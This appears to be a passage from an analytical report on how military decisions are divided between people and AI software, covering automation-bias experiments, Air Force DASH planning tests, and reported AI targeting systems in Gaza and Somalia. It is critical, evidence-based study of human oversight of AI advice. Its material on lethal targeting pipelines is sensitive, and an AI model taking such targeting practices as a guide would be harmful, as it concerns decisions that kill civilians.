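- Engineers have records of the person's past answers together with the true answers.
- The person's accuracy on each kind of case will stay the same after the software arrives.
- Her accuracy doesn't depend on how many cases she receives or on how hard they are.
- In the basic version, every error is equally bad, so bombing a lorry full of people counts the same as missing an empty launcher.

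The person may have information that the software lacks, which is one of the best reasons to defer to them. But the software can learn only how much this information helps on average in cases that look alike to it. It can't detect, for example, that an analyst received a crucial phone call this morning.

Mozannar and Sontag mostly simulated their experts. In one experiment they used real people's labels for small photographs to imitate an average person, who was right 95.2 per cent of the time. The combined system was right 96.3 per cent of the time. The software decided the easier half or so of the cases and was right on 99.2 per cent of them, so the simulated person was right on only about 93 per cent of the rest. A real analyst who received only hard cases might also tire, or lose her sense of what an ordinary case looks like.

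Dividing decisions between people and machines can also produce more bias than either shows alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on offensive tweets, measuring how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the software and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.449 when a common rule based on confidence divided the tweets between them. A division of command decisions that reduces total errors could similarly shift more of them onto one group of civilians.

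Later researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who change, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) deals with experts who receive advice along with the case. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), several of the best-known training methods may fail to find a perfect division of cases even when one exists among the programs they can choose from.

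### Changing the machine's authority during an operation

Designers can also let a machine's authority rise and fall as conditions change. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human automation interaction research*, review the origins of this idea, which researchers call adaptive automation. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, apply it to planning a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city, where the attack could also cut off hospitals. Their formula is:

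Change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

In the simulation, trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so the software's authority at first rises at a rate of 0.18. Trust later collapses, and the software quickly loses its authority.

Maathuis and Cools intend authority to fall whenever uncertainty rises sharply, but these weights don't guarantee that. If uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, as the other quantities seem to, authority would still rise slightly at the starting levels of trust and awareness, even with uncertainty at its maximum. The inputs are assumptions not based on field data, and a team can trust software that is wrong. The simulation is best read as an illustration of how hard it is to write a safe rule of this kind.

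### The air tasking cycle

The joint air tasking cycle, the US military's 72-hour process for planning a day of air operations, shows how the frameworks differ in practice. Planners routinely handle hundreds of targets and have to coordinate aircraft, weapons, crews, tankers and radio frequencies for all of them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe what software could do at each stage of the cycle.

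| Stage | Hours before the flying day | What the staff produce | Proposed role for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72 to 60 | Priorities for the air campaign | Not examined |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | A ranked list of targets | Keep one current list for every headquarters |
| Weaponeering | 48 to 18 | A suitable weapon and aircraft for each target | Gather the data that planners need |
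| Allocation | 48 to 18 | A master plan of aircraft, support and times | Draft the plan for people to review |
| Order production | 18 to 12 | The air tasking order and related instructions | Write the documents for people to approve |

After the order goes out, 12 hours remain before the first flights. Assessment of earlier strikes continues throughout and feeds into the next list.

Weaponeering means choosing a weapon that will have the intended effect. Destroying a building may require a different bomb from putting it out of use for a week. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software could make this choice reliably, so they leave it to experienced planners. They see allocation as the best candidate for automation, because companies such as FedEx and UPS already use algorithms to assign packages to vehicles and routes.

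Allocation also makes late changes difficult. The target list closes 36 hours before the flying day. If a commander then adds a target, planners must take aircraft from another mission. That mission may then need a different tanker and a new time, which can force further changes to the plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to cut allocation from 12–18 hours to perhaps a few, including review, but the system they propose does not exist yet.

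They also say that software would speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours. But these steps overlap, because weaponeering and allocation begin before the target list closes, so together they take only 48 hours. Even if software reduced that to zero, the 12 hours for guidance and the 12 hours after the order would remain, so the cycle would take at least a day unless those periods were also shortened.

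Data are a bigger obstacle than algorithms. Suppose a target requires four missiles, and a squadron has two available pilots and two aircraft that can each carry two missiles. The plan works only if both pilots are qualified to use that missile, and often only the squadron knows whether they are, so planners now have to ask.

### Who would select, match, schedule and approve?

The first row of the next table gives Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's own proposal. The other rows are inferences from each framework's rules, since none of those frameworks was designed for air tasking.

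| Framework | Select targets | Match weapons and aircraft | Schedule flights | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco | People, using a shared list | People, using data from software | Software, with human review | People |
| Fitts's list | People | Software calculates; people improvise | Software | People |
| Ten levels | No recommendation | No recommendation | No recommendation | No recommendation |
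| Four stages, with the 2014 results | People, after software analyses the data | People, after software analyses the data | People, if they may have to take over | People |
| Coactive design | Both, if people can see and change the ranking | Both, if squadrons can correct the data | Both, if planners can fix some flights and rerun the plan | Not settled |
| Prediction and judgement | Software predicts; people judge | People, until squadrons share their data | People set priorities; software plans once it has the data | People |
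| Learning to defer | Cannot apply without true answers | Software for cases it handles better; people for the rest | Poor fit, because flights depend on each other | Not settled |

The frameworks that specify who should approve the plan all assign approval to people. But they mostly assume this, or include it under "judgement", without showing that human approval reduces errors. The stronger reason for human approval is that a commander has legal authority over the force and has to answer for what it does.

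They also mostly leave the choice of targets to people. Learning to defer needs correct answers to train on, and no record gives the correct answer to a question such as whether a bridge matters more than a radar this week. Software can still heavily influence the choice through the data it gathers and the order in which it lists targets.

The clearest disagreement is about scheduling. The four-stage model treats scheduling as choosing actions, so automating it crosses the boundary at which people in the experiments struggled to take over. A staff that has let software write the master plan for a year may be unable to write one by hand when the network goes down. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the danger that armed forces will become less resilient, but still rate allocation as ideal for software.

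Their position is reasonable because schedules are unusually easy to check. A program can test whether every aircraft has enough fuel and whether two flights need the same tanker, and planners can correct a mistake before anyone takes off. Choosing a target is also a choice of action, but no similar test shows that the people in a building are soldiers. The four-stage model puts both scheduling and targeting under decision selection, so it doesn't capture this important difference.

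The comparison with parcel companies has limits. UPS drivers do not work under fire, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge. A parcel company can also tell its software to minimise cost and delay, whereas an air planner with too few tankers has to decide which target to drop from the plan and how much danger to accept for the crews. If software makes that decision using weights an engineer chose months earlier, it is partly selecting targets as well as scheduling flights.

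Goldfarb and Lindsay's warning about poor data also suggests that automating the master plan would be premature until the necessary data are available. The aim of a schedule may be clear once commanders have set the priorities, but a program without data on the pilots' qualifications could quickly produce a plan that the squadrons can't fly.

### The objection that dividing a task changes it

In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticised the whole idea of allocating tasks from a list. They argued that moving a task from a person to a machine creates new work and changes what the remaining people do, although designers tend to assume that everything else will stay the same.

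In air tasking, a planner who reviews a schedule may understand it less well than one who builds it, because she hasn't had to work through the conflicts. A planner who phones a squadron about a pilot's qualifications may also hear that the crews are exhausted. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want a database to replace most of these calls, which they consider tedious, but it would supply only the facts that someone had thought to record.

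Speeding up one task can also increase the demands on another. Maven has helped the Army find and engage targets faster, so artillery units may run out of ammunition sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco therefore propose extending Maven to help plan resupply.

Parasuraman and colleagues accept that automation changes human work, and see this as a reason to choose carefully what to automate. They say a framework supplies a first design, which researchers then test by measuring its effects on workload, awareness and skill. David Kaber adds that the levels of automation are useful and that designers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a framework that predicts poorly isn't useful, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust it.

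The reply works if designers treat the division as provisional. Someone has to do each task, so a headquarters can't avoid dividing the work. But a test of the scheduling program alone would miss the lost phone calls, the shortage of ammunition and the planners' loss of practice. To find those effects, a staff would have to run the whole cycle with the software long enough to form new habits, then switch it off without warning.

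## Do people decide better with machine advice?

Nearly every scheme for dividing the work has a person decide whether to approve the software's recommendations. That person improves the decision only if she is more likely to accept good advice than bad. The difference needed can be calculated, and psychologists have been testing since the 1990s whether people achieve it.

### When a pair beats its better member

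Suppose an analyst has to say whether each vehicle in a set of images is a launcher or a lorry. Working alone, she is right 80 per cent of the time, and a program is right 90 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, 100 images divide up like this on average:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 72 | 8 |
| Analyst wrong | 18 | 2 |

They agree on 74 images, so the advice changes nothing there. On the other 26 she has to keep her own answer or yield to the program. Write *r* for how often she yields when the program is right, and *w* for how often she yields when it is wrong. The pair's accuracy is then:

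0.72 + 0.18*r* + 0.08(1 − *w*)

If she yields to 90 per cent of the right advice and 40 per cent of the wrong advice, the pair scores 0.72 + 0.162 + 0.048, or 93 per cent, which is better than either could do alone. If she yields to only 70 per cent of the right advice and still to 40 per cent of the wrong, the pair scores 0.72 + 0.126 + 0.048, or 89.4 per cent. That is more than nine points above her own score but slightly below the program's.

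To beat the program, she has to reject wrong advice at more than 2.25 times the rate at which she rejects right advice (0.18 ÷ 0.08). She does this in the first case, where she rejects 60 per cent of the wrong advice and 10 per cent of the right, or six times the rate. She falls short in the second, where she rejects 60 per cent of the wrong advice and 30 per cent of the right, or twice the rate.

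More trust can't get her there, because if she yields equally often whether the program is right or wrong, the formula reduces to 0.80 + 0.10*r*, which never exceeds 0.90. She needs some way to tell when the program is likely to be wrong, such as knowing that it mistakes lorries carrying pipes for launchers. Automation bias raises *w*, algorithm aversion lowers *r*, and an analyst can show both on the same day.

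The analyst and the program also need to make different mistakes. If the program's ten mistakes were all on images that the analyst also gets wrong, she could never correct it, and together they could get at most 90 per cent right. This could easily happen when both rely on the same blurred picture.

### What the experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, which is the same arrangement that headquarters use.

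The review measures differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This shortfall was 0.27 for tasks that involved choosing among fixed options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, though its confidence interval includes zero.

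The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The pair outperformed both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface and AI accuracy for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
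|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If errors were independent, the formula implies that people settled about 86 per cent of their disagreements with the AI correctly for birds, but only about 60 per cent for hotel reviews. On the reviews, they would have settled 69 per cent correctly by always siding with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, human review adds least to work that the software does better than the reviewer, even though that work might seem to need it most.

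The shortfall may be a little smaller than it looks, because using the higher of two measured scores as the baseline tends to favour a score raised by luck. The comparison with the better member also matters less to a commander who can't lawfully hand over a decision. Her practical choice is between deciding with advice and deciding without it, and advice helped.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI systems, points out that the shortfall disappeared when the 2024 review counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. That could have meant that better AI was closing the gap. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who wrote the 2024 review, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. Their *AutoAnalysis* (2026) combines 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people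 alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

Only 171 of those 1,955 results, about 9 per cent, come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can't show whether the person helped. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the new review, and humans checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage, so they could have missed a systematic misreading. Still, the two reviews reached similar answers from different studies by different methods, so neither result is likely to be a fluke.

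The new review found better results when people and AI did separate parts of a task than when both worked on the whole task. This fits the idea behind the frameworks for dividing work, but it is a correlation across studies that differed in many other ways. The 2024 review included only three experiments that divided a task in advance, too few to support a conclusion.

### Learning when to trust the machine

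Participants in most of these experiments had little chance to learn what the machine was good at. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the first review. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included any condition with such feedback.

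When people got feedback, human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12). Without feedback, they did slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with effects of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may only make advice more persuasive unless people can find out how often the explained answers are wrong.

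None of the studies varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. If they are right about feedback, the laboratory results are too pessimistic for an analyst who checks her labels against better imagery the next day. The results may be about right, or too optimistic, for a commander who approves strikes and seldom learns who was in the building.

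### Students and pilots with a fallible aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) summarises the results, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail an experiment with the same design and error rates.

Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

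The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag (errors of omission), while students without it missed 3 per cent. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions (errors of commission), although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

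They did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average they guessed that it gave the right instruction 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds.

Accounts of the experiment often leave out that the students with the aid did better overall:

| | With the aid | Without it |
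|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People gave about 11 more correct responses with the aid than without it on ordinary events, and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. If people behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about one event in five. This estimate treats every event as equally important, but an aid that fails mainly on the rare, dangerous events could do harm at a much lower failure rate.

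Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The pilots had been reminded of five other signs that would confirm a fire. According to Aviation Today, nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

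### Advice that arrives before a first opinion

A more recent experiment, by a team that included a researcher from the UK's defence laboratory, comes closer to military work. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people watched a virtual landscape from a drone and decided whether each object on the ground was a target. A marker over each object was red if the AI judged it a target and blue if not. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong and had two and a half seconds to answer.

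When the AI's marker was correct, the 17 participants were right about 90 per cent of the time. When a fast AI gave the wrong colour, their accuracy fell to 50.2 per cent. When a slower AI, which left them time to look first, gave the wrong colour, it fell only to 61.1 per cent. The slower AI was also more accurate overall, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of greater machine accuracy, and the sample was small.

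The researchers also combined the individual answers to simulate teams. A team of eight got only 74 per cent right when the fast AI misled it, because its members tended to make the same mistakes. The study tested no real teams, but the same problem is plausible in any headquarters where several people check a target on the same screen.

### Nine thousand civilians

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI or a human analyst.

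The researchers expected reliance on AI to rise and then level off as people knew more about it. Someone who knows nothing about AI might distrust it, someone who knows a little might overrate both the AI and their own understanding of it, and someone who knows a lot might judge it about right. The results matched this prediction. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most.

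The experimenters could randomly assign who received advice but not how much people knew, so people at different points on the curve may have differed in other ways. The top of the curve is also weak evidence about real experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the survey's questions about AI correctly.

### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) provide the most direct evidence about future officers. In May 2025 they gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

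1. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by three features: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail.
2. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out each time whether they were right.
3. They then classified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. The first five were easier, and the last five hid more of the aircraft.
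4. After most answers, an adviser gave its own identification. The survey described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.
5. Participants confirmed their first answer or changed it.

The main results come from the easier trials with AI advice, because there a careful participant could always check the answer for herself.

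| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed an answer to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| The same, among trials with wrong advice only (regression estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The third and fourth rows describe the same behaviour with different denominators. Each of the 702 civilians did five easier trials, 3,510 in all. The adviser was an AI in four of the nine experimental conditions, which should make about 1,560 trials, close to the 1,592 in the table. So the 9.0 per cent is a share of all the trials with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. Dividing 143 by half of 1,592 gives 18.0 per cent, and dividing 20 by half of 516 gives 7.8 per cent. The regression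 gives nearly the same figures, using only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The higher pair of figures better indicates how often people are misled when the software is wrong. On either measure, the cadets were misled less than half as often as the civilians, and the regression's confidence intervals (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 for civilians) don't overlap.

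### Were the cadets averse to algorithms?

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected right advice about 45 per cent of the time, far more often than they followed wrong advice, but this rate does not measure aversion to machine advice.

The study counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. But a cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly had nothing to change when the advice was also correct. The cadets received correct advice in about 258 trials, and the study classes 229 of these as aversion. All 229 could be real rejections only if the cadets' first answers had been wrong almost 90 per cent of the time. In practice they had been right 77 per cent of the time, which would leave only about 59 trials in which they disagreed with the advice. The civilians' numbers have the same problem. Most of the "aversion" must therefore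 come from people who agreed with the AI from the start, and the published totals can't show whether cadets were more or less averse than civilians.

The same correction probably makes the cadets look better on automation bias. Wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right, and the cadets gave more right first answers. If both groups were as accurate as they were during practice, wrong advice overturned about 10 per cent of the cadets' right answers and about 35 per cent of the civilians'. These are rough estimates, since accuracy may have changed once they were being timed.

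It is also hard to call any of this good or bad calibration. The experimenters chose right and wrong advice at random, so on a question with two possible answers the AI was right about half the time, no better than guessing. A participant who knew this would have ignored the advice completely and been scored as highly "averse".

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of sound judgement, and outside the laboratory a tested system usually deserves more trust. But in the experiment the description had no connection with accuracy, so the result also shows that a reassuring label can sway future officers, which might benefit a company selling such a system.

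### What explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets harder to mislead, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their regression gives little support to the AI part of that explanation. The cadets knew much more about AI, but knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the regression controlled for group.

Skill at the task is another possible explanation. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, when guessing would give 50, so they had little reason to stick to their first answers. The regression adjusts for practice scores and shows no effect, but five rounds are a crude test of skill, because almost one in five people who guessed every time would get at least four right.

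The civilians also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI's mistakes familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task hadn't changed and that most people still know little about AI. That answers only part of the objection, because someone can learn to doubt a chatbot without learning how it works.

The bias may also have little to do with automation. Neither group changed its answers significantly more often when the advice came from an AI than when it came from a human analyst. The participants may have been deferring to the advice as they would to a colleague's.

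The participants were cadets, not commanders, and no lives were at risk if they misread a wing tip. The design could also detect only errors of commission, because participants never had to notice something the AI had failed to mention. Skitka's students missed 41 per cent of events in that situation, and a filter that drops reports would cause the same kind of error.

The timing of the advice also matters. Participants in the West Point study answered before they saw any advice, and wrong advice changed few of their answers. Skitka's students and the drone operators saw the machine's answer while they were still deciding, and it misled them much more often. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. But Maven draws its yellow box before the analyst has looked at the image, so the West Point figures are probably a better estimate of how cadets review a second opinion than of how they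 would use Maven.

### Machine-made plans in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested software that produces courses of action, a larger part of command than identifying aircraft, in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The first took place in Las Vegas in 2025. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind it, said that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality" (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*).

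In the second experiment, that August, the task was to plan attacks on a given set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, reports that the software answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people working without it. According to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*, two companies' systems each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

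Major General Robert Claude, who works on the Air Force's battle-management programme, told reporters that the algorithms had been about 400 times faster than human staff but that not all of their plans would work (Breaking Defense, 2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with a press release from a few days earlier, in which a colonel on the same programme said the experiment had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical".

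A detail in the Air Force's own account supports Claude. The Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in one case 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 per cent. The adjustment was perhaps easy once someone had found the flaw, but that one flaw affected at least a fifth of the output. An officer who compared the machine's plans with each other might never notice it, because so many of them would share it.

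The number of solutions is also a problem. The software wrote 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or 300 for each problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to read them all. In practice, the software has to rank its own plans, and the officer sees only the top few.

### Faster and more viable than people?

According to Nellis Air Force Base, the best system in the third experiment made its plans in less than a minute, and 97 per cent of them were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options met that standard. Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, said his team had observed no hallucinations (plausible but false output). Breaking Defense (2026) called this a stark contrast with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms had made subtle errors.

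These numbers come from the organisation that ran the experiment. How much they mean depends on who judged the plans, by what standard, and whether the judges knew which ones a machine had made. If "viable" means only that the aircraft have enough fuel and can reach the target in time, then a viable plan can still be a bad idea, and software that calculates fuel and routes should easily do better than people.

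The experiment also compares the best machine with typical people. The best team of officers might have scored much higher than 48 per cent, and the average machine might have scored lower than 97. About half of the human planners' options failed, which may mean they were working without their usual tools, colleagues or time. If so, the experiment shows how people plan under those conditions, not how well a headquarters normally plans.

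The claims about speed are also hard to reconcile. Ohlund said the machines were up to 90 per cent faster, but cutting 19 minutes to less than one is a reduction of about 95 per cent. Claude's factor of 400, from the earlier experiment, is far larger than either. The figures probably measure different things, but they all support the modest conclusion that software can draft a plan much faster than people can.

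Most importantly, the headline figures compare software with people, but a commander needs to know how well people choose among the software's plans and whether they catch the ones that would fail. Automation bias gives some reason for concern. A systematic review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has approved 60 good plans in a row may not read the next one closely.

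Suppose she reviews 100 plans from the best system, three of which would fail. She catches two of the three but also rejects five good ones. The accuracy formula counts every mistake equally, so by that measure she has made things worse, with six mistakes instead of the software's three. But rejecting a good plan loses perhaps a minute while the software drafts another, and a plan that fails could kill an aircrew, so catching two failures is well worth rejecting five good plans.

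## What is known of AI-supported targeting in Gaza, Somalia and Ukraine?

Outsiders often can't tell whether software played any part in a strike. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review of systems reported up to September 2024, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) warn that without privileged access it is hard to establish what technology a system contains or what it did in a particular attack. The main evidence for Gaza is testimony from anonymous soldiers, and for Somalia it is a count of strikes and deaths.

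### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has credited Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) with a large role in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It announced on 2 November that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. It has said less about a second system, Lavender, but did not deny its existence, according to Nover in *Israel's lethal AI*. The fullest account of how the two work is a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished. The Post obtained documents and interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them anonymous.

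Gospel proposes places to attack. It searches intercepted communications, satellite images and social media for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military targets, and gives their coordinates. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that militants used to hide where they had dug to bury a rocket. A former officer said that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

Lavender proposes people as targets by scoring how likely each person is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The score rises if someone shares a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appears in Hamas files, or often changes phone number or address. Many innocent Gazans also changed address once the bombing began, so moving was probably weaker evidence during the war than when engineers developed Lavender in 2020. A third system, Where's Daddy?, allegedly alerts the military when someone Lavender has marked returns home,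 often to his family, according to The Conversation.

Before the war, analysts had to confirm a proposed target with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to approve it before it entered the "target bank", the list from which the military plans strikes. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the machine produced 100 a day. That is about 730 times as many, but he gave no error rate for the analysts or the machine.

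### How carefully did people check?

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 in April 2024, was the first public description of the system. It relied on six intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine (2024) identifies only by initials. They said that Lavender had scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people. Fortune (2024) reported these claims but could not verify them. One officer described people as a "rubber stamp" for the machine (quoted in Longreads, 2024). The military replied that the data were only advisory and that people still made the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

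| | Abraham's sources | The Washington Post's sources | The Israeli military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | About 20 seconds a person, mostly to confirm that the target was male | Three minutes to five hours | An officer must approve every recommendation |
| Supporting evidence | No duty to examine the raw intelligence | One human source instead of two; at times only that the target was male; in some cases nothing | People lead the process |
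| Accuracy | Right about 90 per cent of the time | Face matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers doubted that the people were still active militants | The tools made targeting more accurate |

Citing the Post's investigation, Kahn and colleagues say the claim of a review lasting only seconds was "likely incorrect". They attribute the results to the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

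The investigation supports only part of that. Three minutes is far longer than 20 seconds, but the two figures may describe different steps. The Post's sources were talking about analysts vetting a recommendation, while Abraham's officer was talking about a last look before he authorised a bombing. Both sets of sources also say that at times the only check was whether the target was a man. Reviews probably did not take only seconds for every target, but it is plausible that they did for some low-ranking men early in the war.

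Kahn and colleagues make a stronger case about the commanders' rules. Someone had to choose how high a Lavender score must be before a person counted as a target, and commanders decided how much time to spend on the list. The targeting centre had about 300 soldiers. If they had divided 37,000 names equally and spent half an hour on each, every soldier would have needed about 62 hours, or eight working days. They also had Gospel's targets to check, and not all of them were analysts, but the length of the list alone doesn't explain a 20-second review.

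The "90 per cent" figure presumably means that 10 per cent of the names on Lavender's list were wrong, or 3,700 out of 37,000. If Lavender had wrongly marked 10 per cent of Gaza's roughly two million residents, the list would have contained about 200,000 innocent people, far more than the 37,000 names on it. The number of errors also depends on who counted as a militant. According to Fortune, the data set behind Lavender included some civil defence workers. If engineers labelled them as militants, the program would learn to mark people like them, and a check against the same labels would count those marks as correct.

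The limit on civilian deaths per strike probably affected how many civilians were killed more than the error rate did. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the Post that in 2014 the military had accepted one civilian death for a high-level target. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, said the limit in this war was about 15 for a low-level target. If the military struck 100 men from a list of low-level targets that was 90 per cent accurate, it would attack ten men by mistake, while a limit of 15 would allow up to 1,500 bystanders to be killed. Actual deaths could be below the limit, but even one bystander killed in each strike would mean 100 deaths, ten times the number of mistaken targets.

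Israel also used software to estimate how many civilians were near a target, based on drone video and phones connecting to cell towers. But if the limit is 15 civilians, a commander who learns that a building holds 12 rather than 5 may still attack.

But the effects of the rules and the software are hard to separate. Some people familiar with the military's practice told the Post that automation made it easier to accept more civilian deaths, because it quickly generated large numbers of targets, including low-level militants. A permissive rule on civilian deaths in strikes on such militants would have had less effect if analysts could have found only a few of them.

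Senior commanders also lacked information they needed to judge the advice. An analyst could open a prediction to see the data behind it, but the daily reports did not tell commanders whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. An internal audit had found that some of the language software misunderstood important Arabic slang. A commander who didn't know which findings relied on that software could not have known which ones to trust less.

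Two former senior commanders partly blamed the emphasis on AI for Israel's failure to foresee the attack of 7 October. Both had grievances against the leadership of the intelligence unit involved, and intelligence services missed surprise attacks long before AI. Still, the unit failed to act on crucial information it had. An experienced analyst there had found Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

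Much remains unknown, including how many people the Israeli military attacked because of a Lavender score and how many of them were militants. These numbers can't be worked out from the total death toll. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 45,000 deaths by December 2024, more than half of them women and children, but it does not distinguish civilians from fighters, and the Israeli military disputes its count.

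### Somalia before and after Maven

For Somalia, unlike Gaza, there is a date for the software's arrival. According to Manson's book, the US military introduced Maven's algorithms at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The counts below come from a summary of the Intercept article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows.

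| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

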